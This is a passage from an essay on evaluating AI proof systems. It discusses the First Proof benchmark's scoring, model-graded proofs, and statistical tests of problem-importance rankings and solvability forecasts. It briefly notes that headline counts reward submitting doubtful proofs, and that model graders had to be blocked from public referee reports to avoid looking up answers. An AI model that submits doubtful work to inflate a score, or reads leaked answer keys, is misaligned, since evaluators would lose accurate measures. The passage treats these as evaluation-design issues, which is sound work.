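MerLean has more correct solutions than Siege but scores lower when wrong solutions are penalized. First Proof's headline results, such as "9 of 10", count only correct solutions, so a developer that cares mainly about the headline still has an incentive to submit a doubtful proof. Publishing both the count and the penalized score prominently would reduce this incentive.

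These results don't show whether Siege was right to decline the five problems. At least one other system solved each of them, but Siege's own chances might have been poor. Evaluators could find out by asking systems to submit their best attempt at each problem they decline, along with a probability that it is correct, and leaving those problems out of the score. Referees would then have to read the extra attempts, which is the work the penalty was meant to save, so this makes sense only for a small sample.

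The Continual Graph Memory paper tested its own system, Ansatz, on First Proof's ten problems and had a second language model compare the results with the published answers. These grades are a model's opinion, and the paper states that they are not reviews of the proofs. A system can reach the right conclusion by a faulty argument, so the grades aren't comparable with the referees' scores.

### How to test a ranking of problems

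A good test of a ranking by importance would use expert comparisons that played no part in making the ranking. An evaluator could draw 400 pairs of problems from the list, half of them close in rank and half far apart, and have five mathematicians judge each pair without seeing the ranks. If the ranking matched the experts' judgments on 70% of the pairs, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. At the same rate, the margin for the 200 close pairs alone would be about 6.5 points.

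The answers have to stay private until the ranking is final, because a model that can search the web could look them up. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which tests model graders against First Proof's referees, had to block the graders from GitHub and First Proof's website, where the referee reports are public. It also kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. That gives a clear answer key for proofs, but a test of importance should keep the disputed pairs, since they show where a single order may not make sense.

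Before collecting any answers, the evaluator should publish the definition of importance, the wording of the question, the rule for handling ties and the result that would count as a success. Otherwise the evaluator may be tempted to explain away a poor match by saying that the experts had a different kind of importance in mind.

A match rate also needs a baseline. A useful one is how often a single expert agrees with the majority of the other experts. Another is a simple measure of attention, such as djbinder's count of how often mathematicians mention a problem in titles and abstracts. If the models' ranking matched the experts on 70% of pairs and the count matched them on 69%, thousands of comparisons by language models would have added almost nothing to the count.

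Forecasts of which problems AI will solve need a separate test. Each forecast should give a probability that a solution will pass a stated check by a stated date. Suppose AI solves 100 of 500 problems within a year. A forecaster who gave every problem a 20% chance would have a Brier score of 0.16. A second forecaster gave 100 problems a 60% chance and the other 400 a 10% chance. If AI solves 60 of the first group and 40 of the second, this forecaster would get a better score, 0.12, for separating the likely cases from the unlikely ones. Both forecasters are calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide which problem to work on.

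Whether a problem is solved also depends on how much effort it attracts, so a famous problem that ten companies work on may be solved before an easier one that nobody tries. To test judgements of tractability, evaluators should therefore give one solver the same budget for each problem in a random sample, and not just wait for solutions to be announced.

Successive editions of ProofAtlas could provide some of the data. Each edition keeps resolved problems from earlier editions with their original ranks and includes a file of changes since the previous one. A reader could use these to count how many problems in a given edition now have accepted solutions and see how the solved problems are spread across the ranks. The count would have to leave out claims still under review and entries that dropped off the list only because the pool or the judgements had changed. Even a clear pattern would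 be a poor test of the ranking. ProofAtlas isn't presented as a forecast of solutions, and if the top 100 problems were solved faster than the rest, that could be because AI companies had tried them more often.
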